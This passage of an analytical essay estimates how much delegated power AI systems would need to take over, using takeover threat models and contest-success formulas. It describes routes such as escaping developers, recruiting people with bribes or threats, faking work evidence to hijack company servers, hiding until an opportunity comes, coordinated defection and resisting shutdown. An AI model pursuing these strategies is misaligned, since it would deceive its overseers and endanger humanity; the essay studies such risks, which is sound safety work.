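A system might get from the lower standard to the higher by running many copies of itself or by improving itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that the first AI systems able to do all the work of AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with no additional computing power. Forethought expects this to be slowed by the limited number of experiments that a fixed stock of computers can run and by the months needed to train each new model. The improvement would also take place on the developer's computers, probably with the developer's approval, so a system that reached the higher standard this way would have had a lot of delegated power inside one company, even if it had none outside.

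Carlsmith doubts that a minimal superintelligence would be unstoppable. If its developers guarded it reasonably competently, gave it limited time and prevented it from improving itself, it might not have many easy routes to a takeover. But he thinks several routes would become plausible if it escaped, which he guesses it could.

The system would also face the slightly weaker AI systems that already existed. Carlsmith is unsure how much of an advantage the system would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied systems only somewhat better than humans. Competing companies' best systems would be improving at the same time. Kraus likewise expects that there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by then. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead.

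Such cooperation would need its own explanation. Carlsmith asks why all the systems involved would have harmful goals, how they would coordinate, and why they would prefer bargaining with each other to bargaining with people, even though each partner with different goals leaves less for the others. A superintelligence that took over with the help of a million agents inside banks and armies would also have relied on a great deal of delegated power, even though people had given that power to the agents and not to the superintelligence itself.

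Doing damage is also easier than gaining control. A reader of the appeal for takeover mechanisms mentioned Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges but did not let whoever released it use the Iranian nuclear programme to build their own weapons. Another reader answered that a credible threat of destruction is a form of control, because the AI could demand obedience in return for holding back. But the AI would have to reveal itself to make threats, and they would be less credible while it needed people to keep its computers running.

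Bostrom describes a threshold that even human intelligence passes. A patient and careful agent above it could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. But Bostrom assumes that this agent has no opponents, so the threshold doesn't help in judging whether a system could defeat opponents.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that almost any channel would be enough for a superintelligence to take over, while the weak claim is that it would need far less delegated power than human-level systems would. The four premises would have to establish different things to support each claim.

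| Premise | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| A channel to the world | Even a narrow and guarded channel is enough | The system may need broad access, such as jobs in many companies |
| Money, computing power and helpers | The system acquires nearly everything it uses | The system adds much more to what people gave it than human-level systems could |
| Unnoticed, or faster than people respond | This holds all the way up from almost nothing | This holds for the shorter distance that remains |
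| Enough to overpower everyone else | Acquired access is enough by itself | Acquired and granted access are enough together |

In the earlier example, a takeover requires 1,000 units of access. Suppose human-level systems need a grant of 800 units. If a superintelligence could multiply its grant by only 10, because experiments were slow and rival systems were alert, it would need a grant of 100 units. That is one eighth of what the human-level systems need, which fits the weak claim, but far more than a single internet connection. For the strong claim to hold, the multiplier would have to be in the hundreds or thousands.

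How much delegated power a system would need also depends on the chance of success being considered. If each of the four premises in its strong form had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. That is much too low to call a takeover from almost nothing nearly certain, but high enough that a system would need almost no delegated power to have a one-in-ten chance of success.

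Most of the objections count against the strong claim. Slow experiments, unpredictable politics, suspicious regulators and rival AI systems make it harder to start from almost nothing, but they would also hinder human-level systems. To undermine the weak claim, an objection has to show that extra intelligence adds little to a system's ability to gain and use resources. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of objection when they propose limits on persuasion and forecasting, but the weak claim could still hold if hacking and invention had no similar limit.

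The weak claim is a comparison, so it would also be false if human-level systems could themselves take over with very little delegated power, even if everything in the strong claim were true. Cold Takes supports this possibility by comparing human-level AI systems to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet, who might threaten civilisation using only the internet.

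## Why human-level systems would need far more delegated power

The people on that imaginary planet would be frightening because there were so many of them. One skilled person with an internet connection could not overthrow civilisation, and a single human-level AI system could do little more than that person, except copy itself. Whether human-level systems could take over therefore depends on how many copies there would be and what they would control.

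### How many copies could run

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training a system has enough machines to run many copies. Holden Karnofsky estimated how many in the Cold Takes essay, using a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that human-level AI might need. He assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each.

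That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people. Karnofsky considers it only a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more machines and look for ways to fit more copies onto each machine, so their number might soon reach billions.

Karnofsky chose these figures in 2022, and training runs are still far smaller than 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶. A forum analysis, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a rough figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026. According to the same analysis, such a model produces 60 to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and uses 1.3 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each one. At two operations per parameter, one copy needs about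 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| | Karnofsky's assumption for about 2036 | Rough estimate for a leading model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Copies that could run for a year | About 300 million | About 200,000 |

The estimate for 2026 is about 1,500 times lower, almost entirely because training runs are smaller. According to Epoch AI, they have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030. The forum analysis projects slower growth, to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2031.

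The number of copies is a poor guide to how much work they could do. A language model writes faster than people think and can run all day, but it may need far more words to solve the same problem. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, accounts for both differences. OpenAI had enough machines for its model GPT-5 to produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do the programming a person does in a day, which would make it equal to only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covered only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

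The best models of late 2026 are not a full substitute for office staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of its publications, lists a November test of six models on the institute's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The first systems to meet such a standard might do so only by working through each problem at great length, so fewer copies could run at once. Speed could partly make up for this. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, although those copies would already be superintelligent.

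The first human-level systems might be equal to several million workers, while the world has several hundred times as many human workers. These systems could do serious harm, but to match humanity they would have to grow enormously or already hold powerful positions. Even the first systems would start with a large amount of computing power that people had given them.

### A base that people could not switch off

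Even 300 million copies would be easy to defeat if people could cut power to the buildings they ran in. Karnofsky accepts that people might attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AI systems would therefore first need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers, do research and build military equipment without interference.

The systems might get a headquarters by recruiting people through bribes, threats, lies or honest promises of good treatment after the takeover. These allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property. Or the systems might exploit security flaws at the company that ran them and fake the evidence of their work, so that they could use the company's own servers as their headquarters.

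All this would be much easier if AI systems were already widely deployed. Systems that already operated large numbers of drones could use them to defend territory, or could offer to help a government in return for protection. Karnofsky suggests that the systems would mostly behave well until such an opportunity came, much as a discontented population doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning.

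Once a headquarters existed, it could grow and become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The systems could also spread across several hidden sites and help manufacture robots that contained a secret means of control.

Without wide deployment, systems with only human skills would find it hard to get a headquarters. Any recruit might go to the police, and the systems would be no better than human conspirators at predicting who would. They would also have to do most of their jobs properly and plot in the time left over, because a company that pays to run a million AI workers will notice if nothing gets done. Systems that already ran the company's accounts, security and power supply would need to hide far less.

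Kaj Sotala argues that an AI would not need to be superintelligent at everything to be dangerous, only good enough at a few "crucial capabilities" such as manipulating people, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. The skill it needs depends on the defences it faces, and it may need no special ability at all if it holds a powerful enough position. For example, a person with the authority to launch a nuclear power's weapons could start a world war without any superhuman skill.

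However, starting a nuclear war would not put an AI system in control of anything. To take over, human-level systems would need the power to keep things running as well as destroy them, which would require holding many jobs rather than one.

A critic of the 2036 scenario, writing in the same year as Karnofsky, thought it left out governments. At 2021 prices, a training run of 10³⁰ operations would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. The critic therefore expected states to pay for human-level AI and direct its use, probably during a bitter contest between the United States and China. They might use it for drones, mines and domestic surveillance before scientific research. They might also build research sites with their own power supplies and missile defences, much like the closed cities of the Soviet nuclear programme. The protections that people had deliberately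 built into such a site would also make it an excellent AI headquarters.

The same critic doubted that anyone could quickly make use of hundreds of millions of new workers. A manager given a million staff would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy. Research would need physical testing and regulatory approval before it led to products, while the first developer's lead might last between six months and two years. More capable AI systems could do some of the managing, and the critic still found the takeover plausible without such large numbers. But if the critic is right about the delays, a large AI workforce would gain power more slowly than Karnofsky suggests, and human-level systems would depend even more on what governments had put them in charge of.

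### Turning against people together

A separate headquarters would matter less if AI systems ran most important institutions and turned against their operators at about the same time (*correlated defection*). In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes how this could happen. Systems that sought influence would at first be useful and look harmless so that people would give them more to do. A few would misbehave early. For example, an automated company might run off with its investors' money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People would fix these problems, but if they were good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that showed how much danger they were in.

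Eventually, Christiano writes, "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". The systems would then have less reason to cooperate, since they could expect to keep whatever they seized. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some automated systems would fail, putting others in situations their training had not prepared them for, and frightened people would make further mistakes. The breakdown could look much like an ordinary disaster at first, but it would leave behind capable, influence-seeking systems that people could not remove.

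A takeover might also happen without violence. Military leaders could give an order and find that nothing happened, and any attempt to restore discipline would have to go through the same automated institutions. A reader of the essay objected that such descriptions make people forget about robot armies. The reader argued that any army worth having would be automated by then, leaving no human force that could make the systems obey. A bloodless takeover would therefore still require deep delegation in the armed forces.

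All of this requires the AI systems to act together, or at least at the same time. Karnofsky assumes that they would, in order to ask what would happen next, and says little about how they would coordinate except that they could email each other. The assumption also supports Karnofsky's reply to the objection that rival companies' and governments' AI systems would keep each other in check, since they would not do so if they all joined the same side.

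Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of power-seeking. In unilateral power-seeking, one AI system takes control by itself. In coordinated power-seeking, several systems work together. In uncoordinated power-seeking, several systems stop obeying people, but they don't help each other or expect help.

To see how much this matters, suppose one AI system holds 10% of the world's total capacity to produce and fight. Other AI systems run 60% of the rest, which is 54% of the total, and people run the last 36% themselves. Three companies made those other systems, and each company's systems run 18% of the total.

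| What the other AI systems do | Capacity used against people | Capacity used for people | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep working for people | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| All stop work | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| One company's systems join the first system | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| All join the first system | 64% | 36% | 0% |

If the other systems merely stopped work, the first system would face opponents holding 36% of the total instead of 90%. It would still be much weaker than they are, but would have a far better chance. If the other systems all joined it, AI systems would hold 64% of the total and might win without being more skilled than people. The amount of delegation is the same in every row, so a threshold for human-level systems is incomplete if it ignores coordination.

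Computing power gives a rough idea of how divided AI systems are now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the most of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that was only 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide, and all five developers together probably used less than half. Computing power is an imperfect measure, because it leaves out weapons and factories and because one company's model can run inside thousands of other companies. Even so, a revolt by a single developer's systems would have faced a great deal of computing power on the other side.

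Defection may well spread from one AI system to others. Carlsmith notes that copies of one model are very likely to share the same flaws, and that models from different companies may too, because the companies train them in similar ways. But systems with the same flaws need not share the same aims. If each copy wanted power for itself, the copies would be rivals.

Uncoordinated defection requires no agreement, but the systems might defect at different times. If one model turned against people in March and another in September, people would have six months to find out what went wrong and fix it. Carlsmith suggests that one revolt could set off others, even if the systems had planned nothing together. The disorder might improve every system's chances, a crackdown might threaten systems that had so far stayed hidden, and some systems might want a share of the winnings.

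The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that AI agents can coordinate without being told to, but those agents belonged to one company and were all trying to pass the same test. There is no comparable evidence that agents from rival companies, with jobs in different institutions, would agree to risk those jobs for a common aim.

### Few AI systems and plenty of spare chips

Karnofsky argues that deploying very few human-level systems as a safety measure could be even more dangerous than deploying many. If people kept human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power, the rest would be available to any system that escaped, which Carl Shulman described as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system could recruit a few human allies and hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself. The copies would earn money, the allies would use it to rent more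 servers, and the operation might look like an ordinary investment firm from outside.

Such a system could grow more easily if AI workers were scarce. By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, an hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 from a human programmer cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5. Competition should push the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the systems where AI workers are common, but where they are rare, an escaped system could charge the human rate and pay for at least five more hours of work with each hour it sold. If it spent that income on running more copies of itself, twenty doublings would take it from one copy to about a million.

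Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. If each copy of a human-level system needs Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second, each chip could run about two copies at the efficiency that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI. That would be enough for more than 40 million copies worldwide.

Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, calls this kind of surplus a "hardware overhang", meaning that computers have become powerful before anyone has the software to make full use of them. Sotala treats it as a route to a decisive advantage separate from the gradual transfer of jobs to AI systems, though one could add to the other.

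The case is an exception to the simple trade-off between capability and delegation, because a system of only human ability might have a chance of taking over even though people had delegated almost nothing to it. In terms of granted and acquired access, the spare chips would raise the multiplier m without making the system any cleverer. Holding back deployment could lower the delegation threshold, because it would leave more chips unused and fewer other AI systems to compete for them or help catch the one that escaped.

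It is less clear that the real world would work this way. Epoch AI reports that AI chips were in short supply in 2026 and that the price of renting them had risen by about 30%, so an escaped system would have to outbid paying customers. It could not hide on household computers either. The forum analysis estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion total parameters, which take up about five terabytes of fast memory even when compressed. A single copy would need a set of specialised, closely linked chips, and the companies that own these chips could check who was renting them.

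A society cautious enough to ration human-level AI would probably guard its chips as well. The danger is greatest where people limit deployment for some other reason, such as cost or slow regulation, and leave large data centres poorly protected. The spare chips there would let the escaped system run enough copies of itself to overcome its shortage of numbers. But it would still begin with no weapons, and would have to use those copies to gain physical power while human institutions still fully controlled their armies.

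### Losing control without an attack

Humans might lose control by delegating a very large amount of power to AI systems, even if those systems never attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems and without a sudden jump in their capabilities.

Their argument starts from the reasons economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer both on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and neither can function without them. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government funded by taxes on those workers has good reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and the government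 could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits, so it would need its citizens less.

Competition would push people towards this outcome even if they disliked it. A company that had a person check every decision would lose business to one that did not, and a cautious country would fall behind its rivals. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profited from AI would have increasing amounts of money to spend on changing the law and public opinion. People might grow richer while making fewer of the important decisions or, in a harsher version, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford to live.

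Christiano's essay describes a related scenario in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure. An automated police force told to reduce complaints might do so by suppressing them. People would correct such failures for a while, but the systems would eventually become too complicated for anyone to understand and correct. The process might also begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people working with AI assistants may outcompete those working without them. If those people let the assistants' values replace their own, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still officially did it.

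None of this is a takeover as defined here, because the AI systems do not seize anything. But it affects how to interpret the top of the chart. If AI systems already run nearly everything and nobody can change what they do, people have no control left for an attack to take away, so a low success rate for such attacks would not be reassuring.

Delegating power to AI systems does not by itself permanently disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Shareholders let managers run a company but can still dismiss them. A country could likewise let AI systems run its power grid and tax office without losing control, as long as it could replace them or change their instructions. That would become much harder if no one else knew how to do the work.

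Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to disaster. Many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of trust in institutions, gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. This too could happen without any AI system gaining control. A weakened society would also be easier to take over, so AI systems might need less delegated power than against a healthy one.

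Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe changes that reinforce one another, with hardly any that counteract them, and leave out most of the ways people would respond. Jedlička expects people to organise and resist, different countries to take different paths, and some changes to be reversed. Expecting AI to become very advanced might even be enough to cause major conflict over it before it did. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think those who resist would lose out to those who do not.

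Which of them is right may depend on when people start to resist. Strikes and boycotts work because employers need workers and shops need customers, so both would become less effective as AI systems replaced people. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that societies will gradually delegate that much power, but a much weaker reason to expect resistance to work in a society that has already done so.

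## How the delegation threshold falls as capability rises

As AI advances from human level to superintelligence, the delegation threshold might fall gradually, drop suddenly or stop falling at some point. A simple model of conflict makes it easier to see which assumptions lead to each outcome. Nobody has fitted the model to data on AI, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

### A formula for the chance of winning

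Economists describe conflicts with *contest success functions*, formulas that calculate each side's chance of winning from the resources on both sides. Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known one in 1980 to study how interest groups compete for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the approach also suits wars, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits.

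The simplest version works like a raffle, in which a side that buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance of winning. Suppose AI systems hold a share *a* of the world's resources and people hold the rest. Suppose also that each unit of resources buys the AI side q tickets for every ticket it buys people. The AI side's chance of winning is then

p = qa ÷ (qa + 1 − a)

The *effectiveness ratio*, q, would be 10 if AI systems got ten times as much out of each server, drone and dollar as their opponents did. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) gives the same kind of formula for contests in which one side has a built-in advantage, such as a good defensive position. Under the *linear rule*, the AI side's chance reaches 50% when a = 1 ÷ (1 + q), so with a q of 10 it would need one eleventh of all resources.

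Researchers already apply contest functions to AI, though not to a conflict between AI systems and people. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses one to model two countries racing to build superintelligence. In that model, a country with a slight lead is more likely to win when there is less uncertainty about the technology. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) uses Tullock's formula to model the chance that hackers breach a company. The company's use of AI raises that chance and its security spending lowers it. For example, a company with four units of AI and one of security has an 80% chance of a breach.

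### When numbers count for more than skill

Under the linear rule, ten times the skill makes up for having a tenth of the resources. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued that numbers matter more than this in modern battles. A swordsman faces about one opponent at a time, so a general with twice as many men cannot use all of them at once. Riflemen can all fire at the same few targets, so each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. The larger force gains twice, because it fires more shots and has more soldiers to share the enemy's fire.

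Lanchester derived the *square law* from these two rates. Under this law, the strength of a force is the quality of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. In one of his examples, 1,000 Blue soldiers fight two groups of 500 equally good Red soldiers, one after the other. Blue loses 134 soldiers destroying the first group and has 707 left after destroying the second. In another, 500 soldiers with magazine rifles are an even match for 1,000 with single-shot rifles. Each of the 500 has to be four times as effective to make up for having half the numbers.

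If the square law held for a conflict between AI systems and people, the two sides would be evenly matched when q × a² = (1 − a)², which gives a = 1 ÷ (1 + √q). The table compares the two rules.

| Effectiveness ratio q | Share for even odds, linear rule | Share for even odds, square law | Share for 90% odds, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 24% | 47% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 8.3% |

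AI systems with no advantage in skill (q = 1) would need half of the world's resources to have even odds, which resembles the claim about human-level systems. The share they need falls quickly as q grows, but it never reaches zero under either rule. To have even odds with a millionth of the world's resources, they would need a q of about a million under the linear rule and about a trillion under the square law.

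The two rules differ less if AI systems are better at defence as well as attack. Lanchester's measure of quality, q, compares how fast the two sides lose units. A soldier who shoots ten times as fast as the enemy has a q of 10, and one who is also ten times as hard to hit has a q of 100. For a q of 100, the square law gives a threshold of 9.1%, the same as the linear rule gives for a q of 10. Compared with the linear rule, the square law therefore raises the threshold most for AI systems that are excellent at attack but easy to stop, such as skilled hackers running on servers that their owners can unplug.

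Under the square law, a side is also weaker if it fights in separate groups. Lanchester calculated that an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 if it fights them one after the other, but that the two armies combined would be nearly twice as strong as the army of 50,000. If people fought as four equal blocs and the AI side could fight them one at a time, the share it needed for even odds would fall from 50% to 33% at a q of 1, and from 24% to 14% at a q of 10. The AI side could instead be the divided one, if its copies were scattered over many data centres and people found them one by one.

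It is unclear which rule suits a takeover better. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* explains that individual ability matters most when a battle is a series of duels, while numbers matter most when a larger group can gang up on isolated opponents. Terrain can determine which happens. In the simulated battles and ant experiments in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023), small groups of strong fighters did better against large groups of weak ones when the surroundings were complex. A conflict spread over thousands of separate computer networks might resemble a battle on complex terrain, because defenders in one company could not easily help those in another. A fight over a single data centre would be closer to one on Lanchester's open battlefield.

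There is little evidence for any such formula, even for ordinary wars. Horwood, MacKay and Price, using data from several air campaigns, found that air combat does not follow the square law and that it works differently for attackers and defenders. If that were also true of AI, q would depend on whether the AI systems were seizing something or defending it. Jia and Skaperdas found very little research that estimates contest functions from real battles. One problem is that, for the Second World War, the main set of battle data gives only the ratio of the two sides' strengths, which is not enough to test formulas based on the difference between them. Lanchester answered critics of his mathematics by pointing out that military authorities and newspapers already counted the soldiers on each side, which is a cruder calculation. The same defence applies here, since anyone who says that AI systems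 would need "most of the economy" is estimating *a* without stating q.

### Who is on each side, and what counts as winning

The formulas divide the world into two sides, but some AI systems might help neither. In an earlier example, one AI system had 10% of the world's capacity, other AI systems had 54% and people had 36%. The table shows the effectiveness ratio the AI side would need for even odds, depending on what the other AI systems did.

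| What the other AI systems do | q needed, linear rule | q needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| All keep working for people | 9 | 81 |
| All stop work | 3.6 | 13 |
| One company's systems join the first system | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| All join the first system | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The AI side could have even odds while being considerably less effective than people if all the other AI systems joined in, but it would have to be 9 or 81 times as effective as people if they all stayed loyal. In this model, uncertainty about what other AI systems would do therefore matters as much as a large difference in skill.

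A conflict can also end in a stalemate, which would not be a takeover. For example, AI systems might hold a few data centres that nobody dared to attack, while people kept control of everything else. Jia and Skaperdas describe a formula that allows for this by multiplying the opponent's strength by a number greater than 1. If that number is 2, two equal sides each have a one-in-three chance of winning, with a draw in the remaining third of conflicts. The share that the AI side needs for a 50% chance of outright victory then rises from 50% to 67% at a q of 1, and from 9.1% to 17% at a q of 10.

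The threshold also depends on how predictable the contest is. Tullock's general formula raises each side's strength to a power. The higher the power, the more reliably the stronger side wins, up to the extreme case, matching Lanchester's equations, where the stronger side always wins. With a q of 10 under the linear rule, the AI side needs a share of 1.1% for a one-in-ten chance of winning and 47% for a nine-in-ten chance. Raising the strengths to the fourth power changes those shares to 5.5% and about 15%. In an unpredictable contest, AI systems could therefore have a small but real chance of taking over at levels of delegation far below those that make success likely, whereas in a predictable one they would go from almost no chance to near certainty over a fairly narrow range of delegation.

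### Growth before the fight

The share *a* includes everything the AI side controls when the conflict breaks out, whether people gave it those resources or not. To find out how much people would have to delegate, we have to add growth to the model. Suppose an AI system's share doubles every d weeks, and nobody stops it for T weeks. Its share then grows by a factor of 2^(T/d), so the share it needs at the start is smaller by the same factor. This factor is the multiplier m that turns granted access into total access, written here in terms of doubling time and the time before anyone intervenes.

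The table applies the linear rule to an AI system that goes unopposed for 20 weeks. Its share doubles once in the slow case. In the fast case it doubles every two weeks, growing to 1,024 times its starting size.

| Effectiveness ratio q | Share needed for even odds | Starting share, slow growth | Starting share, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% | 0.009% |
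| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.001% |

Growth can matter more than effectiveness in this model. A fast-growing system with no advantage in effectiveness needs a tenth of the starting share of a slow-growing system with a q of 100. If computing power were the only resource that counted, a starting share of 0.009% would be about 1,800 of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that companies had bought by the end of 2025.

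The number for the fast case with a q of 1 is also the least believable in the table. To reach 50%, the system would have to take over a quarter of the world's resources in the last two weeks, without anyone stopping it. A system with a q of 100 would need to reach only 1%, and growth to that share would be much easier to hide. In a more realistic model, growth would slow as the system's share became large, but this alone changes little. If the ratio of the AI side's resources to people's resources doubled every two weeks, instead of the AI side's share, the 0.05% in the table would become 0.1%.

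T depends largely on people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents returned to the internet 11 days before people fully discovered what they were doing. If the agents' access had been doubling every two weeks, it would have grown by only about 70% in that time. Better monitoring shortens T and better computer security lengthens d, so both raise the delegation threshold even if AI systems keep improving.

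### Other shapes the line could have

In all these examples, the required share falls smoothly as q increases, but other assumptions produce curves with different shapes.

*A sudden drop.* The growth model assumes that the AI side grows. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of AI agents that break into computers to start more agents, while people find and shut some of them down. If each agent works alone, the population grows only if an agent's chance of success in each round, multiplied by the average number of new agents per success, is greater than the share of agents lost per round. For example, if 10% of agents are lost per round and a success brings half a new agent on average, the chance has to be above 20%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the population, because successes and losses both rise in proportion to it.

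If the agents work together, a larger group is more likely to succeed. A group below a critical size then dies out, while one above it keeps growing, even if the individual agents are identical. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

The critical size can fall very quickly as agents improve. Suppose a joint success enlarges the whole group by half, so the chance of success must still be above 20%. Suppose also that each doubling of the group removes 2% of its remaining chance of failure.

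| Chance that one agent succeeds alone | Group size needed for growth |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 360 |
| 10% | About 57 |
| 15% | 8 |
| 20% | 1 |

In this example, agents that are four times as successful can start from a single copy instead of several hundred. If a takeover depended on this kind of growth, the delegation threshold might stay high through several generations of AI and then fall to almost nothing within one or two. A safety test on a small group of agents could miss the danger. Companies already run large groups. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem.

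They present their model as a toy theory, not a forecast. It assumes that the agents never run out of computers to break into, and that people shut down the same fraction of agents however many there are. A large population would probably be easier to notice and would use up the badly protected computers first, so growth might stall well before the agents could threaten a government. The model gives a reason to expect a sudden drop in the number of agents needed to start growing, but starting to grow is only part of what a takeover requires.

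The linear rule treats all resources as interchangeable, so enough skill can make up for a lack of any of them. The threshold would stop falling if the AI side needed a minimum amount of something that skill could not replace, such as machines to do the work of the people who keep its power stations running. If that minimum were 5% of the world's resources, the threshold would follow the linear rule until q reached 19, then stay at 5% as q rose further. Growth could lower the share the AI side needed at the start, but only as fast as it could acquire this resource. If its supply of suitable machines doubled every year and it had half a year to grow, it would need to start with about 3.5%.

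Whether the delegation threshold can reach zero depends on the contest function. In Tullock's formula, a side with no resources always loses, which fits the remark that a superintelligence would need *almost* no delegated power. Hirshleifer preferred a formula based on the difference between the two sides' resources, in which a side with nothing still has some chance. In his examples, such a side wins 12% or 2% of the time against an opponent with 100 units, depending on how much weight the formula gives to the difference. Taken literally, this would mean that an AI system with no resources could have a 12% chance of taking over. But Hirshleifer's reason for the formula was that a country which surrenders does not lose everything, because the victor would have to spend resources to find and carry off all the spoils. An AI system that people had confined might also keep something, but it would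 not have taken over, so the formula is weak support for a threshold of zero.

The threshold can rise with capability only if something else changes too, most likely the strength of the defenders. The ratio q compares the AI side with its opponents, and a superintelligence's opponents might have help from the somewhat weaker AI systems that Carlsmith expects to exist already. Suppose an AI system is 10 times as effective as people working without AI help, which gives a q of 10 and a threshold of 9.1%. Its successor is 100 times as effective as unaided people, but by then loyal AI systems have made the defenders 20 times as effective. The successor's q is therefore only 5, and the threshold rises to 17%. This result depends on the defenders' AI systems staying loyal.

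A fall in delegation can look like the threshold line bending back. In Choi's model, a company may use less AI when the AI gets better, because it gives more capable systems wider access and a breach then does more damage. This happens only where a breach is very damaging and the company has weak control over what its systems can reach. It would reduce how much power is delegated to AI systems without changing how much they would need to take over.

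### What odds an AI would accept

AI systems able to take over might not try, and others might try with little hope of success. Carlsmith analyses the choice by comparing an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. In Carlsmith's example, an employee thinking about hacking into the company's payment system has to weigh the value of the money, the chance of getting caught, how bad that would be, and how good life is without stealing. A dislike of stealing also counts against the plan, even if it would work.

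Let S be the value that an AI places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed attempt and N the value of not trying. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F to the AI. That is more than N when

p > (N − F) ÷ (S − F)

Under the linear rule with a q of 10, the AI side would need 9.1% of the world's resources for even odds of success. If S is 100 and F is 0, the share at which it would attempt a takeover depends on how satisfied it is without attempting one.

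| Value of not trying (N) | Smallest chance of success the AI would accept | Share of resources at which it would try |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 29% |
| 20 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |

These figures are thresholds for attempting a takeover, while the earlier tables give thresholds for succeeding. A fairly contented AI, with an N of 80, would not try with a share below 29%, although it would have better than even odds from 9.1% upwards. Between those two shares, people would be safe only because the AI was satisfied with its situation. An AI with an N of 5 would try at 0.5% and would almost certainly fail.

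Changing these values moves the attempt threshold without affecting what the AI could do. If failure were as bad for the AI as success was good (an F of −100), an AI with an N of 20 would need a 60% chance of success before it tried, and the share at which it tried would rise from 2.4% to 13%. A strong dislike of lying or breaking into computers would have a similar effect. If it took 30 points off the value of an attempt, whether or not the attempt worked, the same AI would need a 50% chance and would try at a share of 9.1%. Carlsmith suggests combining efforts to shape AI systems' values with limits on what they can do, just as societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

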